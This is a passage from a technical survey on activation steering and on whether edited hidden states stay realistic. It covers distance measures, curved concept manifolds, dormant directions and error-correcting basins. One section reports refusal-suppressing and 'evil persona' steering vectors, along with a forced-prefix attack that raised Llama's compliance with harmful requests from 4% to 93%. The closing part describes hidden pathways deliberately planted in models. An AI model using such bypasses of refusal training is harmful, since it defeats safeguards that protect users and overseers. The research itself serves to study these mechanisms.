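In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied overlap in artificial hidden states that they built from known directions. For one concept, they computed the mean difference and a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The ratio was strongly related to how well the mean difference matched the concept's true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. In six real language models, the ratio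 predicted how strongly steering shifted the answers towards the target (correlation 0.76).

Steering vectors may therefore fail more often because they pick up other features that happened to co-occur in the examples than because the true directions overlap. But this evidence concerns only the effect on the target, and a vector could work very well on its target and still affect other concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives overlap a larger role and uses it to explain why the same vector has different effects on different inputs.

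### Probes that respond to meaningless changes

A linear probe can only find concepts that the network encodes along straight directions, so some researchers use small neural networks as probes instead. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that these probes are most justified in the earlier and middle layers, where classes don't have to be separable by a flat boundary. But a flexible enough probe can learn to predict almost any label, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Their extreme example is a language model trained to write captions from the hidden states of a frozen image network. The language model is technically a probe, but the quality of the captions depends heavily on the language model's own abilities.

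A flexible probe causes a further problem for editing, because training constrains its output only at states like those in the training data. Suppose a state's first coordinate, z1, encodes edema, and its second, z2, is almost exactly 0 in normal states. Near one patient's state, the probe's output happens to be z1 + 50 × z2. On normal states, this is an accurate reading of z1. But the shortest edit that raises the output by 2 adds 0.04 to z2 and less than 0.001 to z1. The probe now indicates edema, although z1 has hardly changed.

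Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness in image classifiers. An attacker follows the classifier's slope to find a pixel change that is too small to notice but flips the answer. Laguna's distance term doesn't prevent this, because it favors short edits. A linear probe can have this fault too, but its slope is the same everywhere, and the usual penalty on large weights limits its steepness. A nonlinear probe can have a different steep slope near every state.

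The edited state is very close to the original but slightly abnormal. Its effect on the classifier's answer depends on the later layers. If they don't respond to z2, the answer stays the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use edema. If they do respond to z2, the answer may change for reasons unrelated to edema. This reasoning shows only that such edits are possible, and how often they occur depends on the probe and how it was trained.

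### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts have no single writing direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, then averaged its hidden states for each correct answer (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). The averages for the seven days form a loop in calendar order. Months also form a loop, while letters and ages lie on open curves. *Curveball Steering* (2026) lists other cases, including helices in models that do modular arithmetic.

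If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the state for any day. The vector that takes Tuesday exactly to Friday can also overshoot when added to other states. It would take Thursday to a point 2.5 from the centre.

When Wurgaft and colleagues moved states along such straight lines, the model's predictions jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, the probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age. Over the four kinds of concept, predictions along the straight paths differed from the model's unedited predictions about 2.8 times as much on average as predictions along paths that followed the curve. The straight lines began and ended at normal averages, so the points in between caused these disruptions.

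Moving hidden states in a straight line can also disturb other concepts when the states normally lie along a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small language model long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution's mean and spread. The researchers then took hidden states from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the average state for lists with a mean of 700. Both sets of lists had a standard deviation of 100. The edit was meant to change the mean, but when the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions' spread was much too wide and the states had left the curve.

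A wide spread can also occur without an edit. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions broadened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The edited state may therefore be unlike any produced by a list with a steady mean, but fairly similar to one produced just after the mean changes.

Behaviours such as sycophancy or a taste for power have no known order, like that of the calendar, from which to predict the shape their states should form, so researchers look for indirect signs that one direction fits badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states from those pairs were well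 separated along the steering vector. It concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai found a similar pattern in their six models, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 between this agreement in direction and the strength of steering. But poor agreement doesn't necessarily indicate a curve. Their artificial states contained only straight directions, and agreement still fell when the mean difference missed the true direction. Noisy examples, or a label that covers several unrelated features, could also lower agreement, and a curved path would not fix either problem.

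## How far does an edited state lie from normal activations?

The length of an edit is a poor guide to how abnormal the edited state is. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the correlation is 0.9, the evidence edit from (0, 0) to (2, 1.8) was longer than the surgical edit to (2, 0), yet ended closer to the ordinary states. Researchers measure this closeness in several ways, which can rank the same two edits in opposite orders. Some measures score a single edited state, while others compare a batch of edited states with a batch of real ones.

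### Scores for a single state

The simplest check is the ratio ‖z′‖ ÷ ‖z‖, the length of the edited state vector divided by its length before the edit. A 20% increase could be abnormal in one model and ordinary in another, because models differ in how much these lengths, or norms, normally vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that norms vary fairly little between inputs in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen language models, but much more in Gemma models.

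A state can have a typical norm and still be unusual. The states (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41) both have norm 2, but if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the first is ordinary and the second hardly ever occurs. Aparin and Gaintseva also rotated hidden states towards a concept direction until the cosine between each state and that direction was 0.7. If the norm stays fixed, the component perpendicular to the direction, which carries everything else the state encodes, has only 71% of the vector's length. Of the four scalings they tried at this strength, increasing the norm by 20% always gave the best predictions of ordinary text, so preserving the norm did not minimize the damage.

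The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread and correlations of the real states into account:

D(z′) = √( (z′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z′ − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the real states and Σ is their covariance matrix. For two coordinates x and y with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

For (2, 0) this gives 4 ÷ 0.19 = 21.1, so D is about 4.6. For (2, 1.8) it gives 0.76 ÷ 0.19 = 4, so D is 2.0. If the states follow a normal distribution, about one in seven has a larger D than (2, 1.8), and about one in 37,000 has a larger D than (2, 0).

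The large gap comes from a direction in which real states barely vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use a standard method to split D² into one term per principal component. These components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the real states vary along them. Each term is the squared displacement along a component divided by the variance there. In the example, the first component points along (1, 1) and has variance 1.9, while the second points along (1, −1) and has variance 0.1. The edit to (2, 0) moves the state 1.41 along each component, which adds about 1 to D² for the first and 20 for the second.

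How unusual a distance of 4.6 is depends on the network. The average D² of real states equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary hidden state with 2,048 dimensions has a D of about 45. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets its cutoff at the 95th percentile of the real states' distances. In the two-coordinate example, that cutoff would be about 2.4, which accepts (2, 1.8) and rejects (2, 0).

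The formula also uses the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist if there are fewer recorded states than dimensions and can be unstable even when there are more. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) handles this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it. To detect unusual inputs, *TrustMix* (2026) averages the squared distance over several layers, because in deeper networks this gave a better signal than the last layer alone. An edit doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, so those layers are irrelevant when measuring its effect.

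Mahalanobis distance describes the real states by their mean and a single ellipsoid around it, so it can be badly misleading when the states form another shape. For example, the seven weekdays from the previous section are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the empty centre of the circle, and each day has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday has a distance of only 0.31, so it appears more typical than any actual day. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a similar example of a point on a sphere that is at an ordinary distance from the mean but differs from every point in the collection.

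Measuring the distance to the nearest real states avoids assuming a shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses

r_k(z′) = ‖z′ − z₍k₎‖

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest recorded state. With many recorded states for each weekday, a real Thursday state has other Thursday states close by, whereas the Tuesday–Friday midpoint is about 0.8 from the centre of the nearest group. The method first scales every vector to length 1, so it needs a separate check for abnormal norms. It also treats all directions alike, and it gives high scores to real but rare states, such as those of patients with an uncommon disease.

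A small r_k suggests that an edited state is realistic, but not that it has the intended concept value, because nearby states can represent a different value. Wurgaft and colleagues describe an encoder whose hidden states represent positions along a line. The states form a curve that folds back on itself, so two states can lie very close together even though they represent distant positions. Distances along the curve correlated almost perfectly with distances between the network's outputs (0.99), but straight-line distances between states hardly did (0.06).

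Grant and colleagues list two scores that follow the local shape of the data. One fits a flat patch to the neighbours of each real state and measures the edited state's distance from the nearest patch. The other approximates the edited state as closely as possible by a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that sum to 1, and measures the remaining error. Both can miss an edited state that lies in line with a patch but far beyond the real states. If all real states lie on a line between −3 and 3, a state at 10 on the same line scores zero on both, because the fitted patch extends past the data and the weights may be negative.

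One can also fit a density model p to the real states and use −log p(z′) as the score. If p is a single normal distribution, this is D² ÷ 2 plus a constant, so it ranks states exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes a wider family of densities with the same property that states at equal Mahalanobis distance are equally likely. A kernel density estimate, another of the scores that Grant and colleagues list, is more flexible. It places a small bell curve of width h on each of n recorded states and adds them up:

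p(z′) ∝ Σᵢ exp(−‖z′ − zᵢ‖² ÷ 2h²) ÷ n

The result depends heavily on h, and in high dimensions a good estimate requires far more states than anyone can record. An unusually high likelihood can also indicate an abnormal state. In a normal distribution with 2,048 dimensions, the most likely point is the mean, yet real states almost never come near it. An edit that averages away most input-specific detail would move the state towards the mean and raise its likelihood. The cutoff should therefore flag scores that are too low as well as too high.

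### What two principal components can show

Laguna and colleagues checked how λ, the weight on the user's concept values, affects the realism of edited states. They used synthetic data, with concepts and answers produced by randomly generated functions, and plotted the first two principal components of a batch of hidden states before and after editing. The edited states mostly stayed near the originals at λ = 0.2, but many lay visibly outside the originals' region at λ = 0.4.

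Their main experiments set λ to 0.8, twice the value at which the shift was already visible, although they advise tuning λ when realistic states matter. On the synthetic data and on animal photographs, predictions after corrections kept improving as λ rose to 3.2, the largest value tested. They measured this improvement with AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and a related score, not with accuracy.

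The later layers evidently still used the corrections when the edited states left the normal region. But all the corrections were true, so a larger λ also gave the network more correct information, and that benefit could have hidden some harm from the unusual states.

A shift visible in such a plot is real, because projecting states onto two axes can shorten but never lengthen the distances between them. Overlap is much weaker evidence that the states have not shifted. The synthetic network's hidden state has 256 dimensions, and the plot for λ = 0.2 rules out a large shift in only two of them. In the two-coordinate example, a plot of the first component alone would wrongly make (2, 0) look safer than (2, 1.8), because they lie 1.0 and 1.9 standard deviations from the mean along that component.

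Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment suggests that the omitted components matter in practice. They tried to detect photographs of house numbers from the hidden states of a network trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles. The first nine of 512 components held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the animal and vehicle photographs with 94.1% accuracy. A Mahalanobis distance computed from these nine ranked a house number as more abnormal than an animal or vehicle 88% of the time, while a distance computed from the other 503 did so 94% of the time. Classifying from those 503 alone was only 20.5% accurate, so a state can look very abnormal along directions that contribute little to the classification.

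This is a problem for Vogels and colleagues' measure, which reduces the states to a smaller number of principal components before computing Mahalanobis distances. They reduce the states because, in high dimensions, distances are less informative and densities are harder to estimate. They argue that the reduced space keeps the two classes apart if the concept accounts for most of the variance. The reduction may preserve the concept's direction, but it gives little information about damage in the directions they discard.

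Whether a plot shows a shift also depends on the data used to fit the components. Grant and colleagues fit them to real and edited states together, so a large shift helps determine the axes and is more likely to show. Components fitted only to real states can hide a shift along a direction where real states vary little. Even with a joint fit, judging plots by eye is unreliable. When Grant and colleagues steered a language model at different layers, the layers with the smallest measured shift did not necessarily have the most normal-looking plots.

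### Comparing batches

One way to compare batches is to train a classifier to tell edited states from real ones and test it on states it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50% means this classifier can't reliably tell them apart, although a stronger one might. The classifier's output for a single state can also serve as a score for that state.

If the real states follow a normal distribution and an edit adds the same vector to all of them, a classifier can separate edited from real states with an accuracy of at most Φ(D ÷ 2), where D is the vector's Mahalanobis length and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A good classifier can therefore be nearly 100% accurate when the edit causes only a tiny shift along a direction with almost no variance, even if the later layers ignore that direction.

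The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the two batches:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The Fréchet distance detects only differences in mean and covariance. It is zero between a ring of states and a round cloud with the same mean and covariance, even though the ring has no states at its centre.

The earth mover's distance is sensitive to such differences in shape. For two batches of N states, it pairs each real state hᵢ with an edited state so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

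minimum over all pairings of (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − its partner‖

Earth mover's distance gets its name from picturing one batch as piles of earth and asking how far the earth must move to form the other. Exact pairing is slow for large batches, so Grant and colleagues use an approximation.

These measures can give different results. Suppose an edit adds either (2, 0) or (2, 1.8) to every state in the two-coordinate example, and that real states which already have the concept centre on (2, 1.8) with the same covariance as the rest.

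| Measure | Adding (2, 0) | Adding (2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis length of the shift | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Best accuracy at telling edited from original states | 99% | 84% |
| Fréchet distance to the original states | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Earth mover's distance to the original states | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Fréchet distance to real states with the concept | 3.2 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance to real states with the concept | 1.8 | 0 |

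The Fréchet and earth mover's distances from the original states are smaller for (2, 0), because they measure plain length and ignore the correlation. They also count the intended change as error. If an edit gives every patient edema, the edited batch should differ from an original batch in which few patients have it. Comparing the edited states with real states that have the concept avoids this second problem.

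Even with the right reference, a batch can look normal when most of its states are wrong for their inputs. Suppose a faulty edit shuffles hidden states at random among patients with edema, so that most patients end up with someone else's state. The batch still contains the same states as before, so the Fréchet and earth mover's distances are zero, and no classifier can tell edited states from the originals better than chance. Single-state scores don't detect the error either, because the model produced each state from a real input.

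The opposite can happen when an edit moves every patient to the same ordinary state. Each state then scores as normal on its own, but the batch no longer has any variety, and both distances between distributions are large.

Detecting a swap requires comparing each input's edited state with its natural counterpart, a real state that the edit is supposed to approximate. Every edited state in Grant and colleagues' experiments has such a counterpart. Experimenters can sometimes create one by changing the input, for example by replacing a name in a prompt, but an X-ray usually has no second image that differs only in edema.

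### Why almost no prompt reproduces a steered state

Mishra and colleagues prove that a language model's edited state is almost always one that no prompt can produce. Their proof uses the squared distance between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces. If the model's activation functions are smooth, this distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so an exact match has probability zero when the starting weights are drawn at random. They rely on earlier work that extends this kind of result to trained models.

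They prove this first for random steering vectors, then for the usual kind, the difference between two averages, provided each average covers at least two prompts. A third theorem covers a vector chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one token. Even then, the two states almost surely differ at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues leave open how far a steered state is from the reachable ones. The reachable states are isolated points, so even a nudge too small to change the output normally misses them. Knowing that no prompt can reach a state therefore doesn't help distinguish a harmful edit from a harmless one. The theorems also don't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision, where rounding could erase a small enough nudge.

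They measured distances in their experiments. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unedited states in three small language models, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every prompt. They tested two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

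When the researchers chose the nearest token anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. One likely reason is that the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to the differences between tokens. Such a vector moves the state away from every candidate by a similar amount, so the original token remains the nearest however long the vector is. Recovering the original prompt therefore doesn't show that the steered state is close to normal activations.

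An unreachable state can still have effects that a prompt could produce. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared adding a token to the prompt with steering the state of an existing token. They studied the effect on attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier tokens. If some direction changes how much attention a token receives without changing the information it passes on, a steering vector can give exactly the same head output as the extra token. The result covers one head at one layer, with all other states held fixed, so it doesn't conflict with Mishra and colleagues' theorems about whole models.

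Quite different states can also produce similar behaviour. When Mishra and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its reply with "Here", the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% under steering. But a version of the model with extra safety training answered none of the requests after "Here" and 91% under steering. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary user could make a model do, but the theorems don't show that the user couldn't get the same behaviour.

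### How to check an edit

No single measure is enough, but a few checks together can catch most of what each one misses. It is essential to compare real states with other real states first, since even two samples from the same distribution never match exactly.

1. Record real states at the layer and token position of the edit, from inputs that already have the target concept value. Split them into a reference set and a held-out set. The reference set should contain many more states than the layer has dimensions. With only twice as many, and normally distributed states, new real states have about twice the average D² of the reference states simply because of errors in estimating Σ.

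2. Score the held-out real states against the reference set using the norm, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest neighbours. Set the cutoffs from these scores. A 95th-percentile cutoff will reject 5% of real states, so rejecting 5% of edited states is no cause for alarm.

3. Score each state before and after the edit, and report the share outside each cutoff as well as the average. Some inputs have unusual states to begin with, and an average can hide a few extreme failures. If a plot is useful, add a separate Mahalanobis distance for the components that it leaves out.

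4. Compute a batch distance between edited and reference states, then compute it between held-out and reference states with the same sample sizes. Luo and colleagues found a Fréchet distance of 0.22 between two sets of real states in a small Llama model and 2.60 in a larger one. A score of 2.6 would therefore signal a clear shift in the first model and none in the second. For the earth mover's distance, Grant and colleagues use the natural counterparts of the edited states as the real batch, so that differences in sampling don't distort the baseline.

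5. Compare each edited state with its natural counterpart where one exists. Otherwise, test whether probes can still read properties of the input that the edit should have preserved, such as the patient's age. This can reveal swapped or averaged states that the other checks accept.

6. Repeat the checks over a range of edit strengths and plot the results beside the network's performance on its task. For Laguna's method, this means including values of λ below and above the one in use.

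## When does an unusual hidden state change what the network does?

An abnormal hidden state can affect the answer only through later layers. Those layers may be unaffected by the abnormality, shrink it, or respond with activity that no ordinary input produces. A distance measured at the edited layer doesn't distinguish these outcomes because it doesn't depend on the later layers.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal activations harmless if it leaves the computation of interest unchanged. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that are silent on ordinary inputs, or if it changes behaviour in contexts that nobody tested.

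### How often edits leave the normal range

Copying a single coordinate from one real state into another can put the result outside the region that real states occupy. In the earlier disc example, such a swap landed r√2 from the centre, outside the radius r. This is the furthest a swap can land, because the distance is √(u₁² + v₂²), where u₁ is the coordinate copied in and v₂ the one kept, and neither can exceed r in size. If the states fill the disc evenly and we pick pairs at random, about 9% of swaps land outside.

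Grant and colleagues prove that nearly every other shape has the same problem. Suppose that swapping coordinates between states in a set never produces a state outside it. We can then start from any state and copy in the first coordinate from a second state, the second coordinate from a third, and so on, so the set must contain every combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do, which rules out the tilted oval that two correlated coordinates usually form.

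Grant and colleagues also measured how far three kinds of edit move states in real language models. The first adds a mean difference. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The third, distributed alignment search, learns new coordinates in which one block carries a chosen variable, then copies that block from one input's state to another's. For all three, the earth mover's distance between edited and real states exceeded the distance between two sets of real states. This was true even of the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, which aren't meant to change any concept. But Grant and colleagues stress that these distances show only that the states diverge, not that conclusions drawn from such edits are wrong.

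### Shifts that later layers ignore

Suppose the next layer multiplies the state h by a weight matrix W, and an edit adds a shift v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output stays the same. For example, a layer that only adds two coordinates together gives the same sum after a shift of (50, −50), even if no real state comes anywhere near the result. The shifts with this property form the null space of W.

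If g is the part of the network after the edit, adding a shift v to the hidden state is harmless over a set of states S when g(z + v) = g(z) for every z in S. The choice of S matters because a shift that doesn't change the output for X-rays of adults might change it for X-rays of children.

A new combination of values can also be harmless if the later layers use one of the values only coarsely. Suppose real states have b near 1 when a is low and near 3 when a is high, but the later layers respond only to the sign of b. Changing b from 3 to 1 while a is high creates a pairing that never occurs in real states, but b is still positive, so the answer doesn't change.

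Whether an unusual state does harm also depends on what the edit is supposed to show. A shift that doesn't change the network's final answer may still change individual units between the edit and the output, which would spoil a study of those units. But a researcher who wants to show that a network ignores some direction has to push states along it, however abnormal they become.

### A silent unit that flips the answer

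One of Grant and colleagues' artificial networks shows how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. A state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), and the next layer has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network adds the three units together and answers A if the total is above 0. Each class has two real states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds this vector to a B state to turn it into an A.

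| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

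Both answers change to A. But the first edited state gets its whole total from unit 3, which is 0 for all four real states. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the edit had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest mixture of real A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 becomes inactive and the network's answer returns to B. They take this to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the normal region, but the check is less conclusive than it looks because the mixture is the average of the two A states and its total is 0, so the network doesn't classify even that average as A. The second edited state, which never used unit 3, moves to the same point and also returns to B.

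An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value k and a third class, C. The score for A is now unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 + k − 1. The highest score wins, with ties going to A. For the first edited state, A wins while k is below 0.75 and C wins above that. For real states, unit 3 is 0, so C can't win until k exceeds 1.25. When k is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore produces C, which neither the original B state nor a real A state would give. Experiments with k below 0.75 would miss this. Since no one can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and trying each edit in varied contexts.

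### An earlier dispute over dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a similar failure in edits that copy a value along one direction. Its simplest example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. The network's hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first coordinate varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

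Copying the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the state for x = 5 into the state for x = 1 changes the latter from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x itself had been changed to 5. The two original states differ along this direction only because of the disconnected coordinate, but the edit also changes the dormant coordinate, which affects the output.

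Makelov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences like "Anna met Tom, and Tom handed a ball to", which should end in "Anna". They looked inside a feedforward block, a part of the model that processes each token's state separately. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. Yet a search found a direction in it along which copying values from a sentence with the names in the other order cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Copying all of the block's activity instead slightly strengthened the preference. At least three quarters of the block's 3,072 internal dimensions are disconnected, because its output has only 768, and removing the disconnected part of the direction reduced the 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main hidden state passed the same check, with an effect of 141% before the removal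 and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

Some of the search method's developers objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the edit in the feedforward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

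Wu and colleagues' main objection is that real states also vary along disconnected directions, so even a good direction will often have a disconnected part. In the copying network, they split the working direction (0, 0, 1) into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Editing along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the one direction that carries the signal would fail the check. However, if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires, the edit raises the output to 5. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the check too, so this network doesn't show that the check works either.

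The two groups disagree less about what happens inside GPT-2 than about whether to call it an illusion. Under Grant and colleagues' distinction between claims, an edit along a dormant direction can show that the direction is able to control the answer, but not that the network uses it on ordinary inputs.

### Small disturbances often fade

Real networks are more tolerant than these examples suggest. *Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described "activation plateaus" in GPT-2, regions around real states where small changes barely affect the output. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) demonstrated them with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. Shinkle and Heimersheim moved gradually from one prompt's early hidden state to the other's and ran the rest of a larger GPT-2 model from each point. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first,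 then switched abruptly and hardly changed again. For others, it changed steadily.

The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with every layer between the edit and the measurement. To find what causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of one kind of component constant along the whole path. Fixing the attention blocks made little difference, but fixing the feedforward blocks removed the plateaus. Training also matters. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found no stable regions in models with random weights, and sharper boundaries in models with more training or more parameters.

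Later layers can also respond to abnormalities that common distance scores miss. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial states from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so Mahalanobis and Fréchet distances would give them ordinary scores. But the real state vectors usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the layers where this difference was clearest, the change in length correctly identified the real state in 96.5% to 99.7% of pairs containing one real and one artificial state, depending on the model. After more layers, the artificial states began to grow at a nearly normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that gradually moves unusual states towards the regions where real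 ones lie.

### Where tolerance ends

Networks tolerate larger changes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early hidden states in six language models and recorded the angle at which a late layer's state had changed by a set amount. They compared concept directions, such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of two of them. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles for the pure directions, α the angle for a mixture, and φ the proportions of the mixture, from 0° (all first) to 90° (all second). The measurements closely fit

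(sin α × cos φ ÷ sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α × sin φ ÷ sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

An exponent p of 2 means mixtures are as disruptive as pure directions, and a larger p means they are less disruptive. The median p was about 2 for random directions and 2.3 for concept directions. If the model is equally sensitive to two concept directions, a p of 2.3 means an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect. In an artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, which corresponds to 12–15%. The true figure for language models may be higher than 5%, because p falls when the tested directions don't match the features exactly.

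Concept edits therefore tend to change the hidden state in directions to which the model is more sensitive, so a test with random noise may overestimate how large an edit can be before it changes the model's output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model preserves individual features while filtering out interference between them, but they note that it might instead be returning states to a curved manifold.

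Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of random directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier finding that sparse autoencoder reconstructions disturb predictions more than random vectors at the same distance from the original state. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a better random baseline, and the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's controls include differences between randomly paired real states, which share the correlations of real activations. These differences also gave a p of about 2.

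To change the answer, an edit has to exceed the model's tolerance at some point. Finlayson and colleagues found that hidden states from English, Chinese and Greek text occupy separate regions of low sensitivity, or basins, with more sensitive barriers between them. They propose that steering works by carrying a state across a barrier, and that it can fail by stopping short of the new basin or overshooting it. To test this, they set the steering strength separately for each state so that the edited state would land at the least sensitive point of the neighbouring basin. On English web text, this raised the share of Chinese next tokens from 74.8%, with the best fixed strength, to 77.9%, and reduced the share of tokens in other languages from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that an edit's effect depends on where the edited state lies relative to the barriers as well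 as on the edit's length.

### Does distance predict harm?

If distance from real states causes harm, reducing it should help. Grant and colleagues tried this with the counterfactual latent loss, an extra training objective for distributed alignment search. For each edit, they average real states that already have the values the edited state z′ should have. With t for this average, the loss is

½ × ‖z′ − t‖² − ½ × cosine(z′, t)

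Minimising this loss brings the edited state close to t and points it in a similar direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving the loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy, which is how often the edits produced the intended answer. On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual objective with a version of the loss that covers only the relevant coordinates. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

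The benefit was clearer when Grant and colleagues learned the edit on one group of classes and applied it to another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used different objectives, which may have affected distance and accuracy separately. The method also requires real states with the desired values, which may be hard to find for rare combinations of concepts. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

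In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance reveals such pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were designed to respond only when a later layer's input went further in some direction than it did on any test prompt, so the models' decisions on those prompts stayed the same. They then made about 1.4 million edits meant to switch "is" to "are" or "he" to "she", or the reverse. An edit that succeeded with the pathways on but failed with them off had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

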